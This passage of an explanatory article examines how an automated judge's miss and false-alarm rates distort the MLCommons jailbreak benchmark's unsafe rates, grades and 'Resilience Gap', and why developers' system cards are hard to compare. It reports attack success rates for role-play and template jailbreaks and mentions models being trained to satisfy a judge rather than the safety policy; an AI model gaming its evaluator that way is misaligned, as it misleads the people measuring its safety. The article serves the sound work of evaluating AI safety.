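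Maple and colleagues tuned the judge to miss few unsafe responses and accepted more false alarms as a result. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses, and their agreement coefficient on the final verdict was 0.88. One person labelled each of the remaining responses.

Error rates could be higher than these on new responses, because the researchers used the labelled set as a development set, to compare candidate judges and choose the best. All 859 responses came from only 15 requests, and the set includes no responses to two attacks that the researchers added later.

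The published false-alarm rate also can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would flag 37.9% of the total even if every response were safe, but this judge flagged only 18.65% under attack. The correction formula therefore gives an impossible true rate of about −42%. Both figures could hold only if more than half of the responses were unsafe and the judge missed essentially all of those. More likely, the labelled set contained a larger share of hard-to-judge responses than the full benchmark. Readers can therefore treat the published error rates as a warning about the judge, but can't use them to correct the score.

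### Whether relative grades survive the errors

Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the absolute unsafe rates as precise, but argue that the judge was stable enough for relative grading. They grade a model by dividing its measured unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 means "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 to just under 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%.

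Dividing a model's unsafe rate by a reference model's rate removes a judge's error only if the error multiplies both rates by the same factor. Missed unsafe responses can do this, but false alarms add a similar amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones for every model, and the reference model's true unsafe rate is 5%.

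| True unsafe rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 10.0% | 0.73 | Good |
| 1% | Very Good | 10.7% | 0.78 | Good |
| 5% (reference) | Good | 13.7% | 1.00 | Good |
| 20% | Poor | 24.7% | 1.81 | Fair |

The models stay in the same order, but their grades change. A model that never gave an unsafe response would receive the same grade as the reference.

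If the judge's error rates differ between models, the models' ranking can change too. Suppose a second model also has a true unsafe rate of 5%, but the judge flags 20% of its safe responses, perhaps because they are longer. Its measured rate would be 23.2%, its ratio 1.7 and its grade "Fair". Maple and colleagues acknowledge that relative grading doesn't remove errors that vary with the length and format of responses.

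The benchmark's own figures show that the judge's false-alarm rate varies with the kind of response. The judge flagged 3 of 192 responses (1.56%) to plain requests about violent crime, so its false-alarm rate there was almost certainly far below the 37.9% on the labelled set. This doesn't prove that the rate also varies between models, but Fiedler found such a difference directly in the biology test.

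MLCommons also reports a "Resilience Gap", the rise in a model's unsafe rate under attack. The judge's false alarms nearly cancel out of this difference if their rate is the same with and without an attack, but attacks may make safe responses harder to judge. Suppose attacks leave the share of responses that are really unsafe at 7% but raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 13%. The measured gap would be 7.4 points, almost the same as the reported average of 7.57.

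Some of the larger effects are harder to attribute to judge error. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, and role-play and template attacks had a measured success rate of 35.7%. Three large models, however, appeared safer under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including models that recognised the attack, models that failed to understand the altered request, and a judge that failed to decode the response, but they don't yet know which is right. Human labels for each model's responses, with and without attacks, would help separate the judge's errors from real differences. MLCommons plans a larger set of adjudicated labels and a redesigned judge for version 1.1.

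### What a developer's own report can establish

Developers usually publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of LLM evaluation and safety, and kept system cards and similar documents separate from those studies. They treat a card as authoritative about the protocol the developer reports, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. They note that organisations use different judges, threat models, numbers of attempts and reporting conventions.

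The choice of judge could make two system cards impossible to compare. Suppose two developers each have a model whose responses are unsafe 10% of the time. The first developer would report an unsafe rate of 9.7% if its judge had the error rates that FAR.AI published, and the second would report 42.5% if its judge had the error rates that MLCommons published. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the second model was far more dangerous.

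Developers can legitimately keep some details of a judge secret, because others could train models to satisfy the judge instead of the safety policy. For this reason, MLCommons shares its judge's component models and prompts only with authorised reviewers. It still publishes the judge's stages, the scoring rules and both error rates. A developer could disclose the same information in a system card, along with the number of labels and who made them, without revealing how to fool the judge.
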